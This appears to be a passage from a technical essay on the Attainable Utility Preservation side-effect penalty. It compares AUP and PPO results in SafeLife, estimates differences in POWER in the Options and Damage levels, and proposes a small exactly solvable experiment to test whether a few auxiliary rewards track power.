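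The penalty may also have helped the agent learn its task through reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide an agent towards good behaviour before it can find that behaviour by itself. On append-still-easy, PPO needed about two million steps to reach its final level of reward, while the AUP agent matched that level after about 1.4 million steps of training on the task. On append-spawn, AUP earned more reward than PPO and its episodes were a third shorter, which gave it less time to do damage.

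Shorter episodes can't be the whole explanation, though. On append-still, AUP's episodes averaged about 780 steps and PPO's about 472, yet AUP did less damage. A useful control would replace the auxiliary network with an untrained one whose outputs vary by a similar amount. If side effects fell just as much, the result would have little to do with optimal value.

SafeLife itself may be the main reason one reward was enough. Damage there is easy and common, and it happens close to the agent. The score also improves even if the agent avoids only some of the damage. In the feature sweep, PPO's score of 4.25 means it disturbed about one green pattern per episode, and AUP's 2.19 means about half a pattern. A penalty that prevents half of all accidents therefore looks successful in SafeLife. In Options, which has only one crate to ruin, the same penalty would fail in half of the trials. So Options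 may have needed five rewards because passing its test required more consistency. This seems more plausible than larger environments needing fewer goals.

Tests in other environments would help decide between these explanations. *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, a public code repository, adapts the method to Procgen, OpenAI's collection of video games with randomly generated levels. The code first learns an auxiliary Q-function for a game such as CoinRun, and can then train PPO agents with and without the penalty. Running this comparison across many games would be a good start, but each game would also need a measure of side effects. Turner lists the number of auxiliary rewards as an open question, but doubts that the answer matters much for AI alignment.

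### Measuring power directly

In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues measured damage to green cells. They did not compute POWER or average optimal value over a broad distribution of rewards, so the experiments don't show whether the one-feature penalty tracks power. Turner writes in his thesis that SafeLife is far too large for the exact solvers that such a calculation would need.

The thesis does include a closer test in Options and Damage. Turner trained one agent with AUP, using 20 random auxiliary rewards, and another without a penalty. Each agent acted for ten steps and then learned which reward function it should really pursue. Its score was the discounted reward from those ten steps plus its optimal value from then on. Turner repeated the scoring for 1,000 random reward functions:

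| Level | Reward functions for which AUP scored higher | Mean advantage of AUP | Median advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 78% | 15.59 | 10.27 |
| Damage | 49% | 1.22 | −0.03 |

We can convert these means into approximate differences in POWER. Every state has the same average reward, so the first ten steps contribute almost nothing to the mean advantage. At γ = 0.996, the contribution from later steps corresponds to a POWER gap of about 0.065 in Options and 0.005 in Damage. So avoiding the side effect preserved noticeable power in Options, but hardly any in Damage.

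Turner was unsure why the two levels differed. One possible reason is that the human in Damage keeps moving, which changes the state at every step and prevents the agent from staying in its favourite one. Once the human disappears, the agent has fewer states to choose from but can stay in the best of them. It could then achieve some goals better and others worse, much as when an agent swaps one pair of rooms for another, but AUP would still penalize the collision.

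The AUP agent was ahead by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage for the goal of completing the task without the side effect. It was behind by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage for the opposite goal, because avoiding the side effect had preserved nearly all of its ability to cause the side effect later.

Turner also tried the penalty without absolute values and got the same behaviour in both levels. This result is hard to interpret, because the formula in the thesis would reward the agent for losing average optimal value. A penalty on the size of the average change would better match Turner's description of the experiment.

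All the auxiliary rewards in this test were random numbers for each state, so it doesn't tell us how well rewards built from features would do. A direct test could use the same kind of small environment:

1. Build a level small enough to solve exactly. An agent and a crate in a six-by-six room have 36 × 35 = 1,260 possible arrangements. A breakable vase on the wall doubles this to 2,520, and with five actions there are 12,600 state-action pairs. The vase should take up very few pixels.
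2. Draw 1,000 random reward functions and calculate their optimal values. At γ = 0.996, this would take about 32 billion simple updates, which one computer can manage. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimated full penalty would be within about 0.08 per step of the true figure for all 12,600 pairs at once, with 95% confidence. The same calculations give an estimate of every state's POWER. Repeat this for other reward distributions, since they may rank the actions differently.
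3. Train encoders with 1, 4, 16 and 64 features on images of the level. For each encoder, draw one, two, four and eight weightings, once with positive weights only and once with both signs. Solve these rewards exactly too, along with some random projections of the pixels.
4. For each combination, check how often the few rewards give a small penalty to an action that causes a large loss of POWER or has a large full penalty.
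5. Replace the exact Q-values with learned ones and repeat the check.

If 64 features do better than one when the values are exact but worse when they are learned, then errors in the networks are a likely explanation for the SafeLife feature sweep. If nearly every reward registers the large losses, including the random projections, that supports the correlation conjecture. If the encoder's rewards register a trapped crate but miss the broken vase, their success depends on what stands out in the images. Eight positive multiples of one feature must rank actions exactly as a single reward does when the values are exact, so any disagreement with learned values would have to come from the networks.
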